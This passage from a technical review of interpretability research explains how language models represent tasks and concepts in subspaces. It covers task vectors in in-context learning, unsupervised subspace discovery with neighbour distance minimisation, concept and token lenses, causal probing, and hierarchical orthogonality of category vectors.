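Retrieval needs fewer rolls because it only has to choose between two dice, but it fails when the die is neither of those two. If a new die lands on one in 30 of 40 rolls, retrieval assigns a probability of at most ⅙ to rolling a one, which is the fair die's value. Counting assigns 31/46, or about 0.67.

Yan and colleagues ran two further experiments with the same design. In one, each task is a set of six hidden weights. The model sees inputs with noisy outputs and has to predict the next output, so learning a new task means fitting a regression. In the other, each task is a Markov chain over six symbols, where the next symbol depends on the current one. Learning a new chain means counting which symbol follows which.

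### Task vectors and their weights

A task vector is the average activation for one task, measured late in the sequence, minus the average over all the tasks:

θₖ = (mean activation for task k) − (mean activation over all tasks)

It resembles a difference-in-means steering vector, except that the comparison is with the average task instead of one contrasting set of texts. Task vectors add up to zero, so two of them point in opposite directions and three form a triangle in a plane. Yan and colleagues propose that a middle-layer activation is approximately a sum:

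h = μ + (β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + …) + ν

Here μ is the average activation at that position in the sequence and ν depends only on the latest token. The weights β are non-negative and sum to one.

This description fits models trained on three tasks well. By the end of a dice sequence, the task and the latest roll explained at least 97% of the variance in every layer. The weights also closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks as evidence accumulated. In the two-dice example, θ_B equals −θ_A, so a probability of 0.75 for die A gives a task part of 0.75θ_A − 0.25θ_A, or 0.5θ_A. The task part starts at zero, rises to 0.5θ_A after the first six and 0.8θ_A after the second, then falls to 0.69θ_A after a two. The triangles in the five-factor experiments represented beliefs in a similar way, but those beliefs were about a process's hidden state rather than which task the model was facing.

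The sum no longer holds in the last layers of the regression and Markov-chain models, where the activation increasingly encodes the prediction. A task vector from the last layer is therefore a poor guide to the task.

To find out whether later layers use the weights, Yan and colleagues replaced the task part of the activation with a randomly chosen mixture. They compared the model's output with the correct prediction for that mixture using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Steering reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. When they swapped two corners of the Markov-chain triangle but stayed in the same plane, the divergence fell only to 0.14. Predicting from the single most probable task instead of the mixture gave 0.09. The later layers evidently respond to the exact position in the triangle,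 so steering the model requires knowing which corner belongs to which task as well as where the plane is.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found the same kind of control in a two-layer model that had memorised a set of Markov chains. When they copied the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain into a sequence generated by another, the model predicted the next symbol using the first chain's transition probabilities.

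### When a model learns to count

To get retrieval and counting in a single model, Yan and colleagues changed the mix of training tasks. Three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%. With 1,024 rare tasks, each appeared in about one sequence in 10,000, too seldom for the model to memorise it. The researchers then tested the model on unseen tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

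As the number of rare tasks grew, the models' predictions went from being closer to retrieval to being closer to counting, and performance on new tasks improved. In the Markov-chain experiment, this change came at around 150 rare tasks. Adding rare tasks also left less data for each one. When the researchers kept each rare task's share of the data constant, the model continued to use retrieval with up to 256 rare tasks, the most this version of the experiment could include, so the number of tasks alone did not cause the change. Widening the model from 32 to 512 dimensions raised the threshold from about 32 tasks to nearly 400 but did not remove it.

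Gibson and colleagues trained on equally common chains and found a threshold at about 94 chains. They attribute it to competition between two circuits. The retrieval circuit averages information over the whole sequence to form a task vector. The counting circuit, known as an induction head, finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and looks up what came next. Slowing the counting circuit's training roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation by giving a late layer the chain's identity raised it tenfold. The same data can therefore produce either kind of model, depending on which circuit develops faster. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar division in pretrained language models, where the attention heads that recognise a task focus on the example answers and those that learn one focus on the query.

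### How perpendicular the new-task directions are

Yan and colleagues first measured how much of the activation on new tasks lies in the plane of the three common tasks' vectors. The share started high in every model, then stayed high in models with few rare tasks and fell towards zero in models with many. A share near zero is weak evidence on its own, because a random direction would average only 2/128.

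They therefore ran a stricter test on a Markov-chain model with 1,024 rare tasks. They searched, without restrictions, for the two directions that matter most for predicting new chains, and measured how much the plane spanned by these directions overlaps the task plane. In layers 2 to 5 (counting from 0), the overlap was between 0.004 and 0.025. For 2,000 random planes, the middle 95% of overlaps ran from 0.002 to about 0.043. In layers 0 and 1, the overlap was 0.145 and 0.079, well above chance.

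The planes in the later layers are thus no closer to perpendicular than random ones. The training history is better evidence. At the middle layer, the overlap was 0.08 to 0.14 during the first 3,000 training steps, or five to nine times the random average. It fell to between 0.014 and 0.026 as the model learned to predict new chains. Training therefore moved the two planes apart, but it's hard to say whether they ended up further apart than chance. The random planes were spread over all 128 dimensions, and if the activations effectively use far fewer, the right chance level would be higher than the measured overlap.

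Some information about new chains stays in the task plane. Yan and colleagues used linear regression to find the subspace from which a new chain's transition counts can be read. This subspace has seven to ten dimensions, and its overlap with the task plane is at least 0.84 in layers 0 to 3, so most of the plane lies inside it. They suggest that the position in the plane records which familiar chains the new one resembles. But the directions that matter most for the prediction are outside the plane.

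### Why new tasks leave the plane

Part of this separation follows from a theorem. New dice can differ in five independent ways, because their six probabilities must sum to one, but the task plane has only two dimensions. If we distinguish ten levels along each dimension, there are 100,000 kinds of dice and only 100 places in the plane. Dice that call for different predictions would have to share almost the same activation, and later layers could tell them apart only by reacting sharply to tiny differences. Yan and colleagues assume a limit on how sharply the later layers react. They then prove that, for some new tasks, the distance between the activation and the task-vector subspace is at least

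(c − δ)/L − C/(2^(d₀/k) − 1)

Here d₀ is the number of independent ways in which the predictions vary, k is the dimension of the task-vector subspace, δ is the prediction error and L is the limit on sharpness. The constants c and C depend on the range of tasks and on how far apart their activations are. When d₀ is much larger than k, the subtracted term almost vanishes, and an accurate model has to use directions outside the subspace.

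For the dice, this form of the bound is uninformative because it is negative. The theorem's assumptions imply that (c − δ)/L is at most C/8, and with d₀ = 5 and k = 2 the subtracted term is larger, about C/4.7. A more general version, which compares dice at closer spacings, can still give a positive distance.

Neither version implies a right angle, since activations that left the plane at 30° could get just as far from it. Yan and colleagues offer two tentative reasons for the right angle. One is that perpendicular directions interfere least when there is room for them, which is also the idea behind superposition. The other is that later layers read the task plane as probabilities of familiar tasks. If information about a new task entered the plane, it would distort predictions on the familiar tasks, so training would remove it.

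The second reason seems stronger, because the common tasks make up 90% of the data and errors on them are serious. But that reason doesn't strictly require right angles, since later layers can also read features separately when their directions are only 60° apart.

### Suppressing each subspace

To test whether the model uses the subspaces separately, Yan and colleagues suppressed one at a time and measured the damage to predictions on common and new tasks. For the new-task subspace, they chose the directions perpendicular to both the task vectors and the token vectors whose suppression did the most harm on the rare tasks. They used six directions for the dice and the Markov chains and two for the regression. The table gives the damage as a percentage of the improvement that the context normally brings, so at 100% the context no longer helps.

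| Experiment | Task vectors suppressed: common tasks | Task vectors suppressed: new tasks | New-task directions suppressed: common tasks | New-task directions suppressed: new tasks | Random directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% | 3% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% | 2% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% | 3% |

The damage is highly selective, which is the best evidence that the model relies on different information for the two kinds of task. This selectivity doesn't show whether the model tends to use perpendicular directions, because the researchers searched only for perpendicular ones. They also subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the relevant part of the activation, which reverses that part instead of removing it. Removing it would probably do less damage.

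Even here, perpendicular subspaces do not rule out side effects. Averaged over the middle layers, suppressing the task vectors removed 12% to 13% of the improvement on new dice and new chains, while suppressing the new-task directions removed only 2% to 4% of the improvement on the common tasks. In the last layer of the Markov-chain model, suppressing the new-task directions reduced performance on the common tasks more than on the new ones, presumably because both kinds of information feed the same prediction there.

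In the dice model, the new-task directions mostly carry a running tally of the rolls. The latest roll, the position in the sequence and the frequencies of the six faces so far explained 83% to 94% of their variance, depending on the layer. The frequencies mattered most in the later layers, as expected if the model were counting.

### Pretrained language models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were 12 word functions, such as translating from English to French or giving an antonym. The unfamiliar tasks applied unusual transformations, such as repeating the word or spelling the answer backwards. Each prompt had 20 examples.

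In each model's best layer, which was always near the middle, the task vectors explained between 51% and 70% of the variance on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, they explained 12% or less in 11 of the models. The exception was Gemma-3-4B, where they explained 41%, but they also explained 38% of the variance on ordinary prose that contained no task. This model's activations share a large common direction, so much of the apparent overlap is probably unrelated to tasks.

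After one example, the weights identified which of five familiar tasks the model was doing no better than chance. After four, they identified it at least 97% of the time. But a clear task vector doesn't guarantee that the model can do the task. In Meta-Llama-3-8B, the weights identified the right task every time after 20 examples, although the model's median accuracy on the first token of the answer was only 8%. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* found separable task representations in models with up to 70 billion parameters, and in that study the quality of the representation did predict performance.

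The results on unfamiliar tasks are weaker evidence than those from the small models. The task vectors came from the 12 familiar tasks, and a thirteenth familiar task might look just as perpendicular to them as spelling words backwards does. Leaving one familiar task out of the set would test this. The researchers also didn't intervene on the pretrained models, so nobody knows whether suppressing one subspace in them would leave performance on the other kind of task intact.

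### A bracket language without task vectors

Task vectors exist only if activations stabilize as the context grows. After many rolls, the dice model's activation depends almost entirely on the die and the latest roll, not on the order of the earlier rolls. Yan and colleagues also built a task where order does matter. Each sequence mixes random digits with the characters of one balanced bracket string, such as (()()), kept in order. There are 16,796 such strings, each with 20 brackets.

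The model's activations encode the full sequence of brackets so far, not just a running count of the open ones. The full sequence left only 2% to 4% of the variance unexplained, while the count left between 58% and 84%, depending on the layer. The activations therefore change with every new bracket and do not settle at one point for each string. We can still average the activations for a string, but the result depends on which positions we include, so there is no stable vector to add.

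The description still worked when the researchers trained models on chains where the next symbol depends on a fixed number of previous symbols, up to ten, as long as the token part ν covered all the relevant symbols. With eight symbols and a memory of five, the task and the latest symbol left 77% of the variance unexplained, while the task and the last five symbols left 2%.

Researchers do not yet know which natural tasks have such a compact summary. Translating single words probably does, since the order of the examples hardly matters, but continuing deeply nested code may not.

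### Steering with task vectors

Adding a task vector gives more weight to a task that the model already knows. In the dice model, every point in the triangle is a blend of the three common dice. If each of them rolls a one at most a third of the time, no point in the triangle will make the model expect a one three quarters of the time. To produce that prediction, we would have to write a suitable tally into the new-task directions. Yan and colleagues suppressed those directions but did not try to write anything into them.

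Some tasks may also be too complex for a single vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector works like a single example distilled from those in the prompt. If so, it should fail on mappings that one example cannot determine, such as a regression with six unknown weights. The paper reports that task vectors in language models do fail on high-rank mappings, which have many independent components.

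For known behaviours, the effect of steering depends on what the prompt has already made likely. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this with personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 example answers in character and added a steering vector at various strengths. Their formula for the log-odds of an answer in character (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is its probability) is

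log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, a probability of 1% rises to 7%, but a probability of 50% rises to 88%. A vector that looks harmless on neutral prompts could therefore have a large effect on prompts that already lean towards the persona. The formula holds only for moderate strengths, and steering had no clear effect in some models, including Phi-4-mini.

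Yan and colleagues used the same personas to study how task-vector weights change in a language model. As they added statements from one persona to the prompt, that persona's weight rose from 0.33 to 0.95, much as a die's weight rises with more rolls. However, the two studies imply different effects of steering. In the dice model, position in the triangle is proportional to probability, so a fixed push should change the probability by a fixed amount until the position reaches a corner. In the persona formula, the change depends on the starting point. The two predictions are hard to tell apart near 50% but differ greatly for a rare behaviour. Steering a language model along persona task vectors would show which one holds.

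## Subspaces found in trained language models

In both earlier cases, the researchers knew what to look for because Shai and colleagues had built the five factors into their data and Yan and colleagues had chosen the tasks. For a model trained on ordinary text, researchers don't have a list of what it represents, and if they name a concept in advance, they will find at most a subspace for that concept. In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) tried to divide a model's whole activation space into meaningful subspaces using only recorded activations.

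### Features that exclude one another

Their reasoning starts from superposition. If the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "a", so the features for different previous tokens never occur together and can share directions with little interference. The features for a token's position form another such group. But nearly every token has both a previous token and a position, so overlap between the two groups would almost always cause interference. A model should therefore superpose features within a group and keep the groups' subspaces at right angles.

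Huang and Hahn checked this in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues. They used 40 features in two groups of 20, with at most one active feature per group, and 12 dimensions to store them in. The network learned perpendicular subspaces for the two groups, and features overlapped within each subspace. The separation weakened when each group was inactive three quarters of the time, because features from different groups were then rarely active together. On this account, a language model benefits less from separating two rare behaviours than from separating a token's identity from its position.

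### Neighbour distance minimisation

The method for finding such groups in a trained model is neighbour distance minimisation (NDM). It works as follows:

1. Record many activations and multiply each by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates the space (and may reflect it) without changing any length or angle.
2. Cut the rotated coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
3. For each activation and each block, find the other activation whose coordinates in that block are closest.
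4. Adjust R to reduce the average distance to these neighbours.
5. From time to time, merge blocks that share too much information, and continue training.

In symbols, steps 3 and 4 minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ ‖hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ − hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾‖, subject to RᵀR = I

where hₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n in block s, and hₙ*⁽ˢ⁾ is its nearest neighbour there. An activation can have different neighbours in different blocks. *Distributed alignment search*, an earlier method, also learns a rotation, but it needs the researcher to specify the variable, a difference that *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) points out.

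To see why close neighbours favour independent blocks, suppose a model stores two unrelated yes-or-no facts, each as +1 or −1 along its own axis, so the activations lie at the four corners of a square. If each block contains one fact, its coordinate takes only two values, and two randomly chosen activations match on it with probability ½. If we first rotate the axes by 45°, each block mixes the two facts. Its coordinate then takes the values −1.41, 0 and 1.41 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the chance of a match drops to ⅜.

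The rotated blocks also depend on each other, since the second coordinate must be 0 when the first is 1.41. But they are uncorrelated, and the variance is the same in every direction. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses only variance, so it cannot distinguish the two rotations.

We can express this dependence using entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is. The mutual information between two blocks is the amount by which learning the contents of one reduces the entropy of the other. Total correlation extends the idea to any number of blocks:

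C = H(X₁) + H(X₂) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, X₂, …, X_S)

Here H is entropy and X₁ to X_S are the contents of the blocks. Rotation leaves the last term unchanged, so reducing the sum of the block entropies reduces C by the same amount. In the example, the original axes give 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits and the rotated ones give 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. Neighbour distances are used in place of entropy because tightly clustered points have low entropy. This is an approximation, since the usual entropy estimate averages the logarithms of the distances, but Huang and Hahn found that taking logarithms did not help.

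The merging step uses mutual information directly, because the distances do not determine how large the blocks should be. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers start with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions. After 20,000 training steps, and every 8,000 steps after that, they estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks and divide it by the pair's total number of dimensions. They merge pairs that score above 0.04, a few at a time, until none are left. The four layers they studied ended up with 11 to 13 blocks each.

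In the toy network, NDM recovered the two groups of 20 features as two blocks of six dimensions. It also found the right division for four groups in 12 dimensions. With 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions, it returned five blocks, because the rotation sometimes got stuck before fully separating the groups.

### What the right angles leave open

Because R is orthogonal, the blocks would be perpendicular whatever the activations looked like, so their right angles are not evidence about the model. NDM also cannot be used to test whether non-orthogonal subspaces would fit better. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) allows for such subspaces by modelling an activation as a sum of a few low-dimensional features. To recover s features that are active together, it assumes s < ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ measures how closely the subspaces align.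 For five active features, μ must be below 1/9, which permits some alignment.

The evidence for NDM's blocks therefore has to come from their independence, their meaning and the effect of changing them. After training, the estimated mutual information between blocks was much lower than between blocks of the same sizes cut from the original coordinates. But the stopping rule allows two 32-dimensional blocks to share up to about 2.6 nats of information (0.04 × 64), which is enough to identify one of 13 equally likely options.

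To find out what a block encodes, Huang and Hahn took an activation and searched about 1.2 million others for those pointing in nearly the same direction within the block. They then compared the texts these activations came from. For the word "a" in a passage about licensing, the matches in one block all came from the word "a" too. In a second block they all came from words following "under", in a third they were all near position 118, and in a fourth they came from texts about licences or permission. Most blocks kept the same role from one text to the next.

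The full division is less tidy. At layer 4 (counting from 0), five of the 11 blocks encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways and together take up 512 of the 768 dimensions. Two other blocks have no clear meaning, and layer 9 has four such blocks.

### Swapping one block between prompts

Subspace patching tests whether the model uses a block. The experimenter runs the model on two prompts and replaces one block of the first activation with the same block from the second:

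h̄ = h + P(h′ − h)

Here h and h′ are the two activations and P is the projection onto the block. The other blocks keep their contents. This is steering with a vector that lies within one block and comes from a particular pair of prompts.

Earlier researchers have traced how GPT-2 Small performs some simple tasks, which makes it a good model for testing this. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads record the previous token. Others detect that "John" is repeated and pass on the name and the position where it first appeared. The last heads use this information to avoid "John" and copy "Mary". Huang and Hahn swapped each piece of information at a layer where the model had gathered it but not yet used it. Another test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which should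 end in a number above 32.

They then used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effect was spread over the blocks. The coefficient is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if one block has all of it. A partition with one enormous block would also get a high score, so they repeated the calculation with each effect divided by the block's number of dimensions, and again with it divided by the block's variance. The table compares NDM with subspaces built by clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set.

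| Information swapped | NDM | NDM, per dimension | Feature clusters | Feature clusters, per dimension | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
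| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Averaged over all five tests and all three versions of the score, NDM reached 0.71, the feature clusters 0.56, PCA at best 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21. Before the correction for size, NDM and the feature clusters scored almost the same, at 0.69 and 0.68. NDM's advantage comes from putting the information into smaller blocks, which are more useful for interventions because swapping a large block also swaps whatever else it contains.

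In the clearest case, swapping one block of 64 dimensions changed the model's preference for the right name by 3.60 logits (the raw scores behind its probabilities), and no other block changed it by more than 0.03. In the year test, one block of 64 dimensions lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, and the next most influential block lowered it by 5 points.

The average of 0.71 is somewhat inflated, since Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings on these same tests, but even the worst setting scored 0.52, far above PCA. The average was only 0.54 to 0.61 with activations from a corpus similar to GPT-2's training data, so the blocks partly reflect the texts used to find them.

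Patching is also known to mislead when it creates activations that never occur naturally. Suppose activations vary along a first axis that later layers ignore, and are always 0 along a second axis that later layers would react to. If we patch the diagonal direction from one typical activation, (−1, 0), into another, (1, 0), we get (0, −1). The output changes, but only because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Huang and Hahn reply that NDM would not choose diagonal blocks here, since the contents of each would reveal the contents of the other. This reply holds to the extent that the blocks are independent, because any combination of their contents could then arise from some text, and a swap would produce nothing unusual.

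### Stored knowledge against the prompt

Nobody has traced such detailed circuits in the two larger models that Huang and Hahn studied, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, so they used prompts that contradict the models' stored knowledge. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then repeats the sentence up to "Literature" for the model to complete. "Literature" would come from the prompt and "Physics" from stored knowledge. Across 552 prizewinners, Qwen gave the prompt's answer about 60% of the time.

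To disable stored knowledge, they swapped in activations from a prompt with an invented name in both places. To disable copying from the prompt, they used a prompt with an invented name only in the first of those places. One block of 256 of Qwen's 1,536 dimensions affected only stored knowledge. After the first swap, the model gave the prompt's answer every time, and after the second, it gave the stored answer as often as before. A block of 64 dimensions affected only copying from the prompt. Some blocks in Gemma were similarly selective, but blocks from PCA or random rotations tended to affect both kinds of answer.

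Here two influences on the same answer can be changed separately, which is closer to what steering requires than a measurement of the angle between vectors. But the researchers selected the best-performing settings and swapped the block at every token. They also do not know whether the blocks carry the facts themselves or something that helps retrieve them, such as a signal that a name is repeated.

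These results support replacing a block's contents with contents from another prompt. Huang and Hahn did not test adding a long vector within a block, which is riskier because it could create contents that no prompt would produce. They also did not look for blocks that control refusal or other broad behaviours. Such blocks might be hard to find, since NDM started from blocks of at least 32 dimensions, and Huang and Hahn suspect that variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, occupy much smaller subspaces.

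### Separating a word's meaning from its spelling

Another way to find subspaces is to look at which information attention heads copy. An attention head multiplies an activation by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O, so the product OV determines what the head can pass on. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used these matrices to separate Llama-2-7b's representation of a word's meaning from its representation of the word's written form.

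Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified these heads in earlier work, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. They gave the model repeated text ending in a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then patched the output of one head at a time, just before the word's second appearance. If this raised the probability of the later piece "ax", the head was probably carrying the whole word, and they called it a concept head. Token heads were those that raised the probability of the next token in random strings.

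Disabling the concept heads made Llama-2-7b worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Disabling the token heads stopped it from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences instead of copying them.

To build a "concept lens", Feucht and colleagues added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads:

L = O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + … + O₈₀V₈₀

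A "token lens" uses the top 80 token heads in the same way. The experiment multiplied the activations of individual words by a lens and tested whether Athens − Greece + China landed nearest to Beijing. The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% on the raw activations to 80%. The token lens did better on spelling changes, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

Spelling can make arithmetic on meaning return the wrong word. Suppose each activation is a meaning part plus a spelling part, the meaning parts obey the analogy exactly, and the spelling parts are perpendicular vectors of length one. The spelling part of Athens − Greece + China then has a squared distance of 4 from Beijing's spelling part but only 2 from China's. The result is therefore closer to Beijing than to China only if the squared distance in meaning between a country and its capital is greater than 2. Removing the spelling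 parts removes this disadvantage for Beijing. The disadvantage would also explain why, when the arithmetic failed, the nearest word was often one of the three already in the sum.

Each lens has full rank, so it discards no direction completely and is not strictly a projection onto a subspace. But Feucht and colleagues kept only the 256 strongest of the 4,096 directions without losing accuracy. Part of the improvement may also come from a lens stretching some directions more than others. Comparing two words after applying a lens L is the same as comparing their original activations with the inner product uᵀLᵀLv. The right angles that matter for meaning may therefore not be right angles under the ordinary inner product.

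For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, the lenses were no better than adding up all the heads. Vector arithmetic cannot capture opposites, because possible − impossible would have to equal impossible − possible. Making nouns plural worked through both lenses, so concept and token information are not cleanly divided. Feucht and colleagues do not measure the angle between the concept and token subspaces, and two random 256-dimensional subspaces would already have an average overlap of only 0.06.

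Better word arithmetic does not guarantee that changing the activations will steer the model. Better evidence about steering comes from *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, in which Feucht and colleagues inserted the outputs of 80 concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The model then produced the Spanish prompt's word in Chinese. Swapping the outputs of a different set of heads, which carry information about the task, changed the language but not the meaning. This is evidence that swapping head outputs can change meaning and language separately. It does not show what would happen if we added a vector along the concept lens's directions to the residual stream, where many other heads and feed-forward blocks would also read it.

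### A concept and everything else

The older approach starts with labelled examples of a concept. Researchers use them to find the subspace that encodes the concept, and treat its orthogonal complement as containing everything else. For a concept with two values, such as singular and plural, the concept subspace can be a single direction. *DePass* (2025) still takes this approach, using a classifier to divide the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into a part for language and a part for meaning.

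*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows why correlations make this division difficult. Suppose 70% of the verbs in a text are "go", always singular, and the other 30% are "walk", always plural. Knowing the verb then gives 0.88 bits of information about number, enough to determine it. To remove all information about number from the complement, we would also have to remove the difference in meaning between the two verbs.

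To solve this, they combine the concept part of one activation with the complement of another, chosen independently, and measure the information in these mixtures. This breaks the correlation, so it no longer counts against the right subspace. NDM instead merges blocks that share information in the text. For example, Huang and Hahn expect it to merge a city's country with its continent. It might likewise put apologising and agreeing in one block if they usually occur together, even if the model could do either alone.

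Guerner and colleagues use four scores, each ideally 1, to evaluate the division of a representation space into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement. Averaged over their concepts and models, the complement had lost 64% of the information about the concept, and the concept subspace contained 50% of it. The average score was 0.77 for keeping other information out of the concept subspace and 0.83 for preserving it in the complement.

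Even so, an imperfect division can be enough for steering. To make a verb plural, the researchers replaced the concept part of the activation with one from a plural context. GPT-2 Large and Llama 2 then gave the requested form the higher probability almost as often as they had originally given it to the correct form, even though the single direction contained only about half of the information about number. The same method failed for grammatical gender in a French GPT-2, so the success with verb number does not show that the method will work as well for other concepts.

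The division also depends on the method used to find it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared two methods for finding gender in BERT, an older text model. Both found a subspace from which a classifier could read gender as accurately as from the full activation. A new classifier could still read gender after the subspace found by logistic regression was removed, but almost none after removal of the one found by LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts. BERT evidently stores gender redundantly, so projecting out one direction can leave usable copies elsewhere. The angle between the gender subspace and another subspace may also change with the method. LEACE does not generally use orthogonal projections.

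Removing the profession subspace found by LEACE made gender harder to read, but removing the gender subspace did not make a person's profession harder to read. Subspace overlap is symmetric, so measuring it could not have revealed this difference.

The size of a subspace also affects what it captures. In the speech model HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues enlarged the subspace for a speaker's identity from 40 dimensions to 700. The larger subspaces captured more about the speaker, but also more about the sounds being spoken. Removing up to 500 dimensions did little harm to recognition of those sounds. The researchers conclude that removing all linear information about the speaker would harm sound recognition, even though the speaker and sound subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

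## Word categories, and how much orthogonality chance explains

The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, and the concept lens of Feucht and colleagues may have improved word arithmetic partly by changing the inner product. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes a particular inner product for the words a model can output, and finds that under it the vectors for nested categories such as "animal" and "mammal" form right angles in a regular pattern. In response, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that random vectors and meaningless categories produce the same pattern.

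### Contexts and words in one space

Park and colleagues study only the final step of a language model. The layers have by then turned the text into a single vector λ(x), and the model has an output vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, so the log-odds between two tokens are

log [P(y₁) / P(y₀)] = λ(x) · (γ(y₁) − γ(y₀))

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Sex and language are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Being an animal and being a mammal are not separable, because no word names a mammal that isn't an animal. If adding a vector v to λ(x) changes only the sex of the next word, it must leave the log-odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, so v · (γ(roi) − γ(king)) must be zero.

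This condition relates a steering vector to a difference between output vectors. It does not yet give an angle between the two concepts, because v need not point the same way as γ(queen) − γ(king). Park and colleagues therefore move both kinds of vector into one space:

g(y) = A(γ(y) − γ₀) and ℓ(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x)

Here A is an invertible matrix, A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of its inverse, and γ₀ is a new origin. A causal inner product corresponds to a choice of A that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular in the new space. Each concept then has one direction for both contexts and words. In an example of the hoped-for result from *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), adding the male-to-female vector might change the odds of "queen" against "king" but not those of "King" against "king".

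As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the model's probabilities stay the same for every A and γ₀. The new inner product ℓ(x) · g(y) equals λ(x) · γ(y) − λ(x) · γ₀, and the last term is the same for every token. The outputs therefore cannot tell us which A is correct. Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ)

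Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Whitening shrinks the directions in which these vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so that their variance is equal in every direction. It uses no information about which concepts are separable.

### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to "mammal" minus "animal"

An ideal vector for "animal" makes animal words more likely without favouring dogs over parrots. It must therefore have the same inner product with every animal word. It must also have the same inner product with every other word, and a suitable origin makes that value zero. Park and colleagues then fix the vector's length so that

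ℓ_animal · g(y) = ‖ℓ_animal‖² for animal words, and 0 for all others

It follows that ℓ_animal is perpendicular to g(dog) − g(parrot), and to the difference between any other two animal words. The vector ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal represents the contrast between mammals and other animals. Under the causal inner product, adding ℓ_animal can leave that contrast alone only if the two vectors are perpendicular:

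ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

This is hierarchical orthogonality. By the same reasoning, "bird" minus "mammal" should be perpendicular to "animal" minus "plant".

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a remainder perpendicular to it, so the two vectors are not perpendicular to each other. For example, if the animal vector has length 3 and the mammal vector has length 5, the remainder has length 4 and the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. If the bird vector also has length 5 and its remainder is perpendicular to the mammal remainder, the cosine between "bird" and "mammal" is 9/25, or 0.36. Park and colleagues therefore expect a sparse autoencoder's features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" to be hard to disentangle, and suggest working with the differences.

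### Tests on Gemma and LLaMA-3

The main tests used Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. The categories came from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested groups. Park and colleagues kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they looked for a vector onto which the category's words have large and nearly equal projections.

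When they estimated the vectors from 70% of a category's words, the other 30% had projections close to 1 on average, as the theory requires, and random words had projections close to 0. When they shuffled the output vectors so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out words had projections close to 0.

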